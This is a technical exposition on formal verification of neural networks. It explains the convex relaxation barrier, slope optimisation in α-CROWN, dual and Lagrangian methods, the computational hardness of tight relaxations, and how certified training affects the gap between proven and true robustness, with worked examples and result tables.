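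A more promising idea is to avoid replacing the neurons with their hulls at all. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, took the dual of the original, non-convex problem. They dropped the equations that connect y to the previous layer and z to y, and added a penalty to the objective instead: each equation's violation times a multiplier. The multipliers can have either sign. A real input violates none of the equations, so its penalty is zero, and minimising the penalised margin gives a valid lower bound for any choice of multipliers. (They stated the problem as maximising a violation, so in their paper the signs are reversed and the bounds are upper bounds.)

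Without the equations, the minimisation splits into a separate one-variable problem for each neuron. For an unstable ReLU, comparing the values at y = l, y = 0 and y = u is enough. Finding the best multipliers is then an unconstrained convex problem, and the verifier can stop at any time and still have a valid bound.

This dual has the same value as the dual of the full relaxation, even though it contains σ itself. Dvijotham and colleagues proved this for ReLUs, and Salman and colleagues generalised it in their Theorem 4.2. The one-variable problem for a neuron amounts to raising a line of a given slope until it touches the graph of σ from below, or lowering one until it touches from above. The rising line would touch low(y), the greatest convex function under σ, at the same height, because a line lies below σ if and only if it lies below low(y). The dual therefore gives the same result for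 σ as for its hull. The general form of this fact is the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, which Salman and colleagues use in their proof.

Theorem 4.2 assumes that the activation layers are non-interactive, so that each input to the layer affects only one of its outputs. Any function applied neuron by neuron satisfies this, as does max pooling if its windows do not overlap. Corollary 4.3 combines the two theorems to show that the full relaxation and the dual of the original problem have equal values for ReLU, ELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), step functions, sigmoid, tanh, polynomials and max pooling with non-overlapping windows.

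The dual of the original problem can still give a tighter bound than bound propagation with poorly chosen lines. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) makes this comparison, using the fact that the convex hull lies inside the region between any two bounding lines. The dual bound is no longer tighter when the lines are optimal.

### Computing every interval with the full relaxation

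The equality applies to methods that use the same intervals. Different intervals give different full relaxations, so proving an upper limit for the whole family takes one more step.

If one interval lies inside another, the ReLU's graph over the narrower interval is part of its graph over the wider one, so its convex hull lies inside the other's. Narrowing an interval therefore adds no points to the relaxation and cannot lower the minimum. For h, if the verifier used [−2, 2] for the last neuron instead of the exact interval [−1, 1], the neuron's upper line would become 0.5x₁ + 1, and the value of the full relaxation would fall from −0.25 to −0.75. Widening the intervals of the first two neurons would not lower the value in this network. Their weights are positive, so only the lower edges of their relaxations matter, and these do not depend on l and u while the neurons are unstable.

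The verifier should therefore compute each interval as tightly as the relaxation allows. Like Ehlers, Salman and colleagues do this by minimising and maximising each hidden neuron's input over the full relaxation of the layers before it. The resulting bound on the margin is the convex relaxation barrier.

No method in the family can give a better bound than the full relaxation, whatever intermediate intervals it computes. When the input set is a box, the intervals of the first hidden layer are exact. Suppose that, up to some layer, the full relaxation's intervals lie inside those of another method. Its triangles then lie inside the other method's triangles, so a smaller set of values can reach the next layer. Minimising and maximising over this smaller set gives an interval inside the other method's, because no choice of lines can give a narrower interval than minimising and maximising over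 the same relaxation. The same argument applies at each later layer and at the output.

A linear bound with tuned slopes can be tighter than a linear program's bound without contradicting this equality, if the two methods use different intervals for the hidden neurons. In *Fast and Complete* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tuned the slopes by gradient descent and got a tighter bound than a linear-programming solver did. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) calls this approach α-CROWN. The solver used fixed intervals from bound propagation with untuned slopes, while gradient descent improved the intervals along with the final bound, so the two methods used different triangles. When Xu and colleagues built a new linear program from the improved intervals, its bound was slightly tighter than the tuned one, and both remain at or below the barrier.

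Bound propagation can reach the barrier if it uses a separate set of slopes for each lower and upper bound on each hidden neuron, and another for the margin, because the equality applies to each of these bounds in turn. A single shared set may give looser bounds, because the slopes that give the best lower bound on one neuron may not suit another neuron, or the upper bound on the same neuron. Self-consistency made fixed lines easy to analyse, but it can loosen the bounds, and Lyu and colleagues drop it in their method for improving CROWN.

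### Intervals from outside the relaxation

A verifier can also take an interval from another source, such as an exact solver run on part of the network. The interval may exclude values that the relaxed earlier layers still allow, and choosing slopes between 0 and 1 may then not be enough to match the linear program's value.

For example, suppose h feeds into one more ReLU, the margin is ReLU(h), and an exact solver has proved that h ≥ 0.25. The new neuron is stable, so bound propagation replaces it with the identity and continues backwards through h. The best slopes then give a lower bound of −0.25, as before. A linear program that includes the constraint h ≥ 0.25 returns 0.25. Bound propagation gives a weaker bound because it uses h ≥ 0.25 only to classify the neuron as stable, not as a constraint.

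A multiplier β ≥ 0 for this constraint brings it back. Since h − 0.25 is never negative on the box,

ReLU(h) = h ≥ h − β(h − 0.25)

and β = 1 gives the bound 0.25. In this tiny network one could read the answer off the imported limit directly. If the margin combined many such neurons, their limits would all have to enter the sum, and the multipliers would determine by how much.

For an unstable neuron, the extra multiplier tilts the lower line beyond the usual slopes. If the upper limit u is binding, the line can have a slope greater than 1 as long as it passes through (u, u). If the lower limit l is binding, the line can have a negative slope as long as it passes through (l, 0). Both lines stay below the ReLU on the interval, and neither passes through the origin. The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues already includes these lines because it minimises over each neuron's interval explicitly.

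Splitting the problem into cases raises the same difficulty. Take the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂) on the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1, and consider the case x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The neuron is linear there, and its minimum is 0. Bound propagation gives −2, because its final step minimises x₁ + x₂ over the whole square without using the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Xu and colleagues note that, after a split, the bound from even the best slopes may not match the bound from a linear program with the same intervals.

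*Beta-CROWN* (2021) gives each split its own multiplier and proves that every non-negative value of the multiplier yields a valid bound. In the example, subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) with β = 1 leaves 0, the correct minimum. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) extends this to any linear constraint added to the problem, with one multiplier per constraint.

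### What the barrier rules out

A common summary of these results is that no linear relaxation can do better than the barrier. Taken literally, that is false. The proof that h is at least 0.25 used the fact that ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) is never less than ReLU(p + q). Applied to the first, second and last neurons of h, this becomes

z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2z₄

which is a linear constraint and holds for every input. The impossible point violates it, since it would require 0 ≥ 1. With the constraint added,

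h ≥ 2z₄ − (x₁ + 1) − z₄ + 1.25 = z₄ − x₁ + 0.25 ≥ 0.25

because z₄ ≥ x₁ is an edge of the last neuron's triangle. One extra inequality closes the whole gap. The barrier applies to single-neuron relaxations, and this constraint ties three neurons together.

A constraint that involves several neurons gets past the barrier only if it uses relations between their pre-activations that come from the layers before the activation. Salman and colleagues also consider the convex hull of an entire activation layer, with the pre-activations ranging independently over their intervals. For a non-interactive layer, this hull is the Cartesian product of the individual neurons' hulls, so the triangles already imply any joint constraint that holds for every such combination of pre-activations. The constraint on h, by contrast, would fail for y₁ = y₂ = −2 and y₄ = 1. Each of these values lies inside its interval,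 but they cannot occur together because the weights force y₁ + y₂ = 2y₄.

Within the single-neuron family, extra computation can tighten a bound only up to the value of the full relaxation. This is true of searching longer for slopes, using more lines per neuron, using curved bounds, and solving the dual instead of the linear program. Running several of these methods and keeping the narrowest interval for each neuron can't give a tighter bound than the full relaxation either, because every interval they produce contains its interval.

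A verifier can still get past the barrier with case splits, intervals from an exact solver, or semidefinite relaxations, which constrain products of neuron values. Salman and colleagues point out that semidefinite relaxations are tighter than the full relaxation on some networks and looser on others, such as those with only one neuron per layer.

The equality also does not determine how far the barrier lies below the true minimum, because that distance depends on the network. If we delete the last neuron of h, the two remaining unstable neurons have positive weights, and the network becomes a convex function of its inputs. The full relaxation then returns the true minimum of 0.25, and so does bound propagation with both slopes at 0.5, the value Wong and Kolter's rule would choose.

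## How hard it is to find the best linear relaxation

Researchers have described the search for the best relaxation as a linear program, as a non-convex problem, and as no easier than exact verification, because they were considering different versions or formulations of the problem. If the pre-activation intervals are fixed, a linear program finds the best bound in polynomial time, although the same problem is non-convex when its variables are slopes. If the slopes also determine the intervals, the search over slopes becomes larger, and avoiding that search requires solving a long sequence of linear programs. If the verifier may relax the whole network at once, instead of one neuron at a time, the best relaxation has no gap, and computing it is as hard as exact verification.

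### Fixed intervals

When the intervals are fixed, the full relaxation of a ReLU network has at most three inequalities per neuron, and its value equals the bound from the best slopes. Solving it therefore also finds the best slopes. Yet Lyu and colleagues proved that searching over bounding lines is generally non-convex when a network has more than one hidden layer.

A maximisation problem is convex if its objective is concave and the allowed choices form a convex set. Every local maximum is then a global one. With one hidden layer, the bound is concave in the slopes. With two, slopes from different layers multiply each other, which can destroy concavity. A network with a single input x between −1 and 1 is enough to show this:

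g(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − 0.25) − 0.5x + 0.25

(Stable neurons can carry the term −0.5x to the output.) The inner neuron receives values in [−1, 1] and the outer one receives values in [−0.25, 0.75]. Both have positive weights, so bound propagation uses only their lower lines. With slope α for the inner neuron and γ for the outer one,

g(x) ≥ γ(αx − 0.25) − 0.5x + 0.25 = (γα − 0.5)x − 0.25γ + 0.25

and the minimum of the right-hand side over the box is

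0.25 − |γα − 0.5| − 0.25γ

The best choice is γ = 0.5 and α = 1, which gives 0.125. This is also the true minimum of g, at x = 0.25.

Suppose a search starts with both slopes at 0, where the bound is −0.25. For small slopes, the bound equals −0.25 + γ(α − 0.25). Raising γ lowers the bound as long as α is below 0.25, and changing α has no effect while γ is 0. No small change improves the bound, so the search stops at its starting point, 0.375 below the best value.

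Multipliers remove this trap. Let q₂ be the multiplier of the edge z ≥ y for the outer neuron and q₁ the multiplier of the same edge for the inner one. In terms of the slopes, q₂ = γ and q₁ = γα. The allowed values are 0 ≤ q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ 1, and the bound becomes

0.25 − |q₁ − 0.5| − 0.25q₂

The bound no longer contains the product, and it is concave. Starting from q₁ = q₂ = 0, raising both multipliers by t raises the bound by 0.75t, until they reach the optimum at 0.5. The slope α is the ratio q₁/q₂, which is undefined when q₂ = 0, where the search over slopes got stuck.

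The same change of variables works for any ReLU network. For an unstable neuron j, let pⱼ, qⱼ and rⱼ be the non-negative multipliers of the edges z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y and the upper edge. If the neuron's output has coefficient aⱼ in the backward pass, then

aⱼ = pⱼ + qⱼ − rⱼ

new coefficient of yⱼ = qⱼ − rⱼuⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ)

and the constant changes by rⱼuⱼlⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ). With fixed l and u, all of these are linear in the multipliers, and so are the coefficients that the weights pass to the previous layer. The final term, −ε Σ|aᵢ|, is concave, and two linear inequalities per input can express its absolute values. The result is a linear program again, however many layers the network has.

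### Intervals that depend on the slopes

Fixed intervals are convenient, but slopes in one layer affect the intervals in the next. Take the running example h and feed it into another ReLU. The full relaxation puts the upper limit on h at 2.25, and the lower limit depends on the slopes. DeepPoly's slopes give −1.75, CROWN's give −0.75 and the best slopes give −0.25. At an input of 0, where the ReLU outputs 0, its upper bounding line has height

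−ul/(u − l)

With u = 2.25, this is 0.98 for DeepPoly's lower limit, 0.56 for CROWN's and 0.23 for the best one.

Xu and colleagues point out that a linear-programming solver cannot adjust the interval bounds l and u while it runs. Treating them as variables would introduce products and ratios of variables, so the problem would no longer be linear. A search that also varies the intervals has more variables than one that keeps them fixed, and it remains non-convex.

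A verifier can still reach the barrier without searching over slopes, by using the full relaxation to compute the narrowest intervals layer by layer. This takes polynomial time because each neuron requires solving only two polynomial-size programs, one for each limit of its interval.

But this takes a lot of computation. A network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons can require 1,000 linear programs before the verifier can bound the margin, and a search for the certified radius repeats them at every radius it tries. Salman and colleagues note that practical networks can have millions of neurons, and so millions of these subproblems. Programs for the same layer can run in parallel, but only after those for the previous layer have finished. The experiments by Salman and colleagues took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

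For this reason, verifiers typically use fast bound propagation for the hidden neurons and save slower methods for the output, according to *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. Solving one linear program per limit is also practised outside neural networks. *GEAR* (2026), which applies bound propagation to general nonlinear optimisation, calls it optimization-based bound tightening.

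A good rule for choosing each neuron's lines from its own graph would also avoid the search. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, tested such rules by comparing three tools on 20 classifiers and found that none was best on all of them. VeriNet certified the largest average radius on 13 classifiers and DeepCert on the other seven.

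Zhang, Wu and colleagues also give a small example in which the least-area rule fails. Two sigmoid neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The lines that enclose the least area around the sigmoid give a lower bound of −0.079 on the margin, which is too low to prove robustness. Tangents at the two ends of the interval enclose a much larger area but give a bound of 0.177, which proves it. The researchers therefore judge lines by the certified radius of the whole network, and show that finding the best ones is a complex non-convex problem. They find provably best lines for networks with one hidden layer, using gradient search, and for networks whose weights are all non-negative, using a fixed rule.

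### Relaxing the whole network at once

All the problems above relax neurons separately. The tightest convex relaxation of an entire network is the convex hull of its graph, the set of all pairs (x, f(x)) with x in the input box. Every point in this hull is a weighted average of points on the graph, so its margin is a weighted average of their margins and cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Minimising the margin over the hull therefore gives the network's true minimum.

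So anyone who could minimise over the hull could also solve the original problem. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* describes producing the tightest relaxation of a whole network as "no easier than the original verification problem". Since that problem is NP-hard, no known algorithm finds this relaxation in polynomial time for every network.

The same is true of linear lower bounds if they don't have to come from single-neuron lines. For h, the constant 0.25 is a linear lower bound on the whole box, and it leaves no gap. Anyone who knows the true minimum can write this bound down, but proving that it holds is the verification problem itself. The meaning of an "optimal" linear relaxation therefore depends on which relaxations a paper allows. The best single-neuron relaxation is computable in polynomial time but can leave a gap.

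### An early comparison of slope search and linear programming

Lyu and colleagues tried to get closer to the best bound with FROWN, a method that uses gradients to search for better lines. They first proved that, at a fixed slope, raising a lower line or lowering an upper line as far as the activation function allows never loosens the bound. This leaves one number to choose per line. For a ReLU's lower line it is the slope, and for a sigmoid or tanh it is the point where the line touches the curve. FROWN adjusts these numbers separately for each neuron it bounds, so different neurons can use different lines for the same earlier layer.

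They compared FROWN with linear programming on MNIST and on a dataset for diagnosing faults in electric motors, running both methods on the same type of processor. The table gives average certified radii for box-shaped input sets, and the time per image:

| Network | CROWN | FROWN | Linear program | FROWN time (s) | Linear program time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor faults, ReLU, 4 layers of 20 | 0.2019 | 0.2247 | 0.2269 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
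| Motor faults, ReLU, 12 layers of 20 | 0.1996 | 0.2496 | 0.2740 | 4.39 | 9.46 |
| Motor faults, sigmoid, 12 layers of 20 | 0.0782 | 0.1510 | 0.1081 | 8.71 | 152.91 |
| MNIST, ReLU, 20 layers of 20 | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 43.31 | 199.40 |
| MNIST, ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10.42 | 446.07 |
| MNIST, ReLU, 7 layers of 100 | 0.0241 | 0.0258 | no result | 44.94 | more than 10,000 |

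For ReLU networks, the linear program kept both lower edges of every triangle and also computed the hidden intervals, so its radius should be the largest that the barrier allows. FROWN's radius is smaller in every ReLU row, as the theory requires. On the 12-layer ReLU network, FROWN achieved about two thirds of the linear program's improvement over CROWN. On the five-layer MNIST network, it achieved nearly all of that improvement in about one fortieth of the linear program's time. The linear program returned no result within 10,000 seconds on the seven-layer network, which is tiny by modern standards.

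The sigmoid row is consistent with the equality between the best lines and the full relaxation. FROWN's radius there is 40% larger than the linear program's, but this program was not the full relaxation. The hull of a sigmoid neuron has a curved boundary, and the program approximated it with at most three lines on each side. FROWN could choose from a continuous range of tangents, including ones that the program didn't contain. The full relaxation still limited both methods.

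Some other results need a different explanation. For inputs in a Euclidean ball, the linear program certified a radius of 0.2494 on a five-layer sigmoid network with 100 neurons per layer, while CROWN certified 0.3233. FROWN also beat the program on one ReLU network with such inputs, even though the program kept all three edges. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the program may have done poorly because the solver did not converge to the optimum, or because the random choice of test images affected the averages. The results are therefore good evidence about running time, but small differences in radius are less reliable.

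On CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, linear programming was too slow to use. FROWN's radius for box-shaped inputs was 9% larger than CROWN's on an eight-layer ReLU network and 38% larger on a sigmoid network of the same size. But on a six-layer ReLU network with Euclidean inputs, it was 0.6% smaller. Zhang, Wu and colleagues criticise FROWN for not guaranteeing larger radii than other approaches, and for scaling poorly because it runs a search for each neuron.

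### α-CROWN

α-CROWN, the method of Xu and colleagues, made slope search fast enough to replace linear programming in many verifiers. It is the source of the α in α,β-CROWN. The method repeats four steps:

1. Run bound propagation with the current slopes, which initially come from CROWN's rule.
2. Compute how the bound would change with each slope, using the same automatic differentiation software that trains neural networks.
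3. Move every slope a small distance in the direction that raises the bound.
4. Set any slope that has fallen below 0 to 0, and any slope that has risen above 1 to 1.

This is projected gradient ascent, and the last step is the projection. For the small network g with the fixed intervals above, CROWN's rule sets both slopes to 1 and the bound starts at −0.5. Taking steps of 0.2 times the gradient gives the following:

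| Step | γ | α | Proven lower bound on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | −0.038 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.65 | −0.034 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.758 | 0.065 |

After three steps the bound is positive, so g is verified even though the slopes are not yet optimal. The second step barely helps because it overshoots the ridge where γα = 0.5. From this starting point the search avoids getting stuck at γ = α = 0, but in general gradient ascent is not guaranteed to reach the best slopes, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

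Every row of the table is a valid bound, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a line below the ReLU. Stopping early can therefore make the bound looser but not unsound. If a solver that works directly with neuron values stops early, its current point may have a margin above the relaxed minimum, and that margin can't be used as a lower bound. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that methods that work with multipliers avoid this problem because their multipliers satisfy the dual's constraints throughout.

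A relaxed point can still help check how much a slope search has left to gain, because no choice of slopes can give a bound above the point's margin with the same intervals. For h, the impossible combination of neuron outputs 0, 0, 1 and 0.5 has margin −0.25, so a search that has reached −0.25 can stop.

Optimising the slopes for T steps takes T full backward passes, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which treats DeepPoly as the special case T = 0. These passes consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) can run in parallel for many neurons and many verification problems. Xu and colleagues report that this can make bounding ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

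### How α-CROWN can beat a linear program

α-CROWN can beat a linear program with fixed intervals because it improves the hidden intervals too. When it calculates the gradient, it includes the effect of each slope on the intervals of later layers. A better slope in the first layer can narrow an interval in the second, which lowers an upper line there and raises the bound on the margin.

In the example that Xu and colleagues plot over 200 iterations, the linear program's bound is at first much tighter than α-CROWN's, because its multipliers are optimal for its intervals and α-CROWN's are not. α-CROWN's bound quickly becomes the tighter of the two. A linear program with the improved intervals gives a slightly tighter bound still, so gradient ascent had not found quite the best slopes.

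The running example shows why this is compatible with the barrier. A linear program that uses the loose interval [−2, 2] for the last neuron of h has an optimum of −0.75. Bound propagation with the exact interval [−1, 1] and slopes of 0.7, slightly below the best value of 0.75, gives −0.35. This bound is tighter by 0.4, despite the imperfect slopes, because the interval is narrower. But both bounds are below −0.25, the value of the full relaxation with exact intervals.

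Xu and colleagues measured the practical effect in a complete verifier that works by case splits. On three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per problem, they compared α-CROWN with a verifier that used linear programs and the same rule for choosing splits. On the deepest network, the average time fell from 2,855 to 82 seconds, and the share of problems that timed out fell from 54% to 1.6%. The α-CROWN verifier examined about four times as many cases on average, 1,439 instead of 365. It also processed cases in batches, so the speedup reflects parallel computation as well as the bounds.

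### Ascent in the multipliers

A verifier can use GPUs while keeping the problem convex. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* divides the full relaxation into pieces, each containing one activation layer and the linear layer after it. Each hidden pre-activation belongs to two neighbouring pieces, so the method makes two copies of it. It then drops the constraint that the copies be equal and adds a multiplier times their difference to the objective.

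For any multipliers, the method can minimise each piece separately, much as in the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues. If the two copies of a pre-activation differ, the method changes their multiplier in proportion to the difference and minimises again. The bound is concave in these multipliers, as *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes, so every local maximum is a global maximum. For ReLU networks, the bound with the best multipliers equals the value of the full relaxation for the chosen intervals.

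The method can solve several hundred linear programs at once on one GPU, but according to Xu and colleagues it typically needs hundreds of iterations to converge for a single case. In their experiments, it averaged 230 seconds on the deepest network, compared with 82 for α-CROWN. On the hard problems for their smallest network, the two methods took about the same time, 628 and 634 seconds. Non-convexity therefore did not clearly disadvantage α-CROWN in these tests, although the times also depend on how each verifier was implemented.

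### Work since 2025

Recent work has not settled whether verifiers should solve a few relaxations exactly or many approximately. *GEAR* contrasts its use of a GPU with that of solvers such as PDLP. These solvers speed up one large linear program with simple iterative updates, while *GEAR* computes many small bounds in parallel, so it can examine many cases at once.

*Fit-LRP* (2026) argues for exact optimisation. It uses linear programming to find the best final linear bound on a nonlinear function, and combines this with existing methods for tightening the intermediate intervals. This greatly reduced the number of cases and the verification time on safety properties of systems that combine software with physical processes. The method, running on an ordinary processor, could outperform leading GPU verifiers on some of the hardest problems. It doesn't yet run on GPUs, and the paper considers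 combining the two approaches vital for larger systems.

*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) extends slope search to general activation functions with SLiR, a method for constructing adjustable lines. SLiR verified more problems than α-CROWN even for GELU (a smooth alternative to ReLU), which α-CROWN has specially designed lines for. SLiR was ahead both before and after optimisation, but took longer to construct its initial lines. Optimising the lines significantly increased the number of problems verified, more so on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

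Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, examine what can still be improved once the slopes are optimal. They distinguish functional loss, which comes from choosing poor linear bounds over a given set of pre-activations, from geometric loss, which comes from using a set that is too large. They show that α-CROWN has no functional loss when the set is a box of intervals. For any weighted sum of a layer's ReLU outputs, some choice of slopes gives a linear function with the same minimum over the box.

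Better slopes cannot remove the geometric loss, because the lines must still be valid for every combination of pre-activations in the box, including combinations that no input produces. This loss can be especially large when the input set is a Euclidean ball. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so in 100 dimensions they are ten times as far away.

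## How large the gap is, and how training changes it

In 2019, Salman and colleagues tested whether poor slopes and loose intervals cause most of the gap, in which case enough computing power would remove it. They computed the barrier itself on networks small enough to allow it. The barrier was closer to the bounds that take little compute than to the true values on MNIST digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, but all the bounds were fairly close to the true values on classifiers trained to be easy to verify.

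### How many images the full relaxation can certify

The first experiment measured robust error, the share of test images that a network gets wrong either as they are or after some allowed change. An attack gives a lower bound on the robust error, because every adversarial example it finds is an error. A verifier gives an upper bound, because every image it fails to certify might be one. Salman and colleagues compared four methods:

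- PGD (projected gradient descent), a strong gradient-based attack
- an exact solver, which represents the state of each unstable neuron by a variable that must be 0 or 1, with a time limit of one hour
- the full relaxation with the tightest intervals it can provide, which gives the barrier
- a greedy bound, which is bound propagation with Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes

The third method accounts for the 22 CPU-years. Verifying a network of 10,000 neurons on ten images requires solving about 100,000 linear programs, which takes roughly 11 days on one processor at ten seconds per program. The whole study required around 100 million linear programs.

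The networks differed in how they were trained. Some had ordinary training. Others had adversarial training, which replaces each training image with an adversarial example that PGD has just found. A third group had training against the relaxation, which minimises a loss computed from Wong and Kolter's bound. These are some of the results on MNIST, in per cent:

| Training | Hidden layers | ε | Error on unaltered images | PGD finds | Exact solver proves | Full relaxation, at most | Greedy bound, at most |
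|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 of 100 | 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Adversarial | 2 of 100 | 0.03 | 1.53 | 4.17 | 4.18 to 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| Adversarial | 2 of 100 | 0.1 | 3.33 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| Adversarial | 1 of 500 | 0.1 | 4.18 | 11.51 | 14.36 to 30.81 | 60.14 | 67.50 |
| Against the relaxation | 2 of 100 | 0.1 | 4.09 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
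| Against the relaxation | 2 of 100 | 0.3 | 39.22 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

In the third row, solving every linear program exactly lowers the upper bound by less than 10 points, from 71.34% to 61.59%. The exact solver ran out of time on many images, so the true error could be anywhere from 16.25% to 34.37%. The top of that range is still 27 points below the 61.59% bound. So for more than a quarter of the test images, the network is provably robust, but no single-neuron relaxation can prove it.

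The second row is more precise because the exact solver left only 1.6 points undecided. In that row, the full relaxation's bound is between 1.7 and 2.4 times the true error.

In the network with one hidden layer, all the intervals are exact, so none of the gap comes from intervals widening layer by layer. The full relaxation still leaves at least 29 points more undecided than the exact solver does, entirely because it relaxes the 500 neurons separately.

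Training against the relaxation narrows the gap. At ε = 0.1, the adversarially trained network with two hidden layers and the one trained against the relaxation have similar error rates, both on unaltered images (3.33% and 4.09%) and under PGD attack (15.86% and 13.39%). But the full relaxation's upper bounds on error are 61.59% for the first and 17.24% for the second. The second network was also easier for the exact solver, which settled every image within the hour.

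At larger radii the relaxed bound is very close to the true robust error, but the networks classify poorly. The network trained at ε = 0.3 has a true robust error of 59.85% and a relaxed bound of 60.17%, and it misclassifies 39% of unaltered digits.

These networks are tiny, and some results are uninformative. For the ordinary network at ε = 0.05, which the table omits, the exact solver proved only that the error lies between 53.37% and 94.04%, so the full relaxation's bound of 97.95% could be far from the true error or quite close to it.

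### Certified radii on deeper networks

The second experiment covered convolutional networks and networks with up to nine hidden layers, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Computing the barrier for whole test sets would have taken too long, so Salman and colleagues used ten images from each dataset. For each image they searched for the largest radius that a verifier could certify and the smallest at which PGD found an adversarial example. The shortfall is how far the full relaxation's radius falls below PGD's, as a percentage of PGD's radius. The table gives mean radii and median shortfalls:

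| Network | Training | Greedy bound | Full relaxation | PGD | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 61% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 44% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Against the relaxation | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 26% |
| MNIST, 9 hidden layers of 500 | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 79% |
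| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.0243 | 0.0276 | 0.0379 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Against the relaxation | 0.0673 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 | 43% |

Based on the median shortfalls, PGD's radius was about 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius across all the MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.2 to 1.4 times for those trained against the relaxation. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.3 and 2.1, and training against the relaxation did not consistently reduce it. This training made the certified radii much larger, as the last two rows show, but PGD's radii grew as well.

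In the network with nine hidden layers, solving only the final linear program exactly, with greedy intervals, raises the mean certified radius by 6%. Computing the intervals by linear programming too raises it by a further 30%. This larger gain is what one would expect if slack accumulates from layer to layer. The radius is still less than a quarter of PGD's.

Ten images is a small sample, and the search was coarse, stopping once it had located a linear program's radius to within 5% of the greedy radius. Several improvements in the results are exactly 5%, including the one from 0.1532 to 0.1608. Some of the shortfall may also come from PGD missing adversarial examples at smaller radii. The ratios are therefore better evidence that the gap is large than of its exact size. Networks with random weights had shortfalls of 41% to 75%, so the relaxation is already loose before any training.

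### One function, two sets of weights

Training can change the gap because the gap depends on a network's weights, and not only on the function the network computes. Bollig's small network, which outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂, had a gap of 0.5 on the box where x₁ runs from 0.25 to 2.25 and x₂ from −1 to 1. The following network has the same output everywhere on that box:

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ + 1) − 1

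The second neuron never receives a negative number there, so it is stable and adds x₂ + 1. One unstable neuron remains. It has a positive weight, so only the lower edges of its triangle affect the bound, and these follow the ReLU exactly. With CROWN's slope of 1, the lower bound is

(x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ + 1) − 1 = x₁

and its minimum on the box is 0.25, the true minimum. The gap is gone, along with the negatively weighted unstable neuron that caused it.

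In larger networks, changing the weights can reduce the looseness of many neurons at once. The upper line of an unstable neuron is too high by at most −ul/(u − l). In methods that use parallel lines, this is also the vertical distance between the two lines, which Tang uses to bound the methods' error. It shrinks as the interval [l, u] narrows and reaches zero when the neuron becomes stable. Training that rewards a higher proven margin therefore favours narrow intervals and stable neurons. Salman and colleagues mention that Xiao and colleagues trained networks specifically to speed up exact verification, with some loss of performance.

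The signs of the weights also affect how tight the bounds from interval propagation are. In the DeepPoly example, interval propagation overestimated z₁ + z₂ because the two neurons depend on x₂ with opposite signs. If both received x₁ + x₂, its interval for the sum would be exact. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite evidence that training with interval bounds improves this "propagation tightness", while training with other relaxations does not.

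### Training on the bound

Training a network for verification in this way is called certified training. Ordinary training minimises a loss that is large when the margins are small. With margins m₁, m₂ and so on, one for each rival class, the usual loss for one image is

log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …)

Ideally, training for robustness would minimise the worst value of this loss over the whole box, but that value is as hard to compute as the true minimum margin. Adversarial training underestimates it by using the margins at the point an attack finds, while certified training overestimates it by using a verifier's lower bounds on the margins. Because these bounds come from a chain of simple operations on the weights, the training software can compute how they change with each weight and adjust the weights to raise the bounds.

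Training with the loosest relaxation often produces the networks with the highest certified accuracy. This is surprising because a looser bound penalises a network for more adversarial examples that don't exist, and avoiding those penalties uses up some of the network's capacity to classify.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five relaxations. They scored the tightness of each one by how many images it certified across a range of radii on a normally trained network. Then they trained a convolutional MNIST network with each relaxation and used the same relaxation to certify it at ε = 0.3:

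| Relaxation | Tightness score | Loss continuous in the weights | Low sensitivity | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| Parallel lines (DeepZ, Fast-Lin) | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
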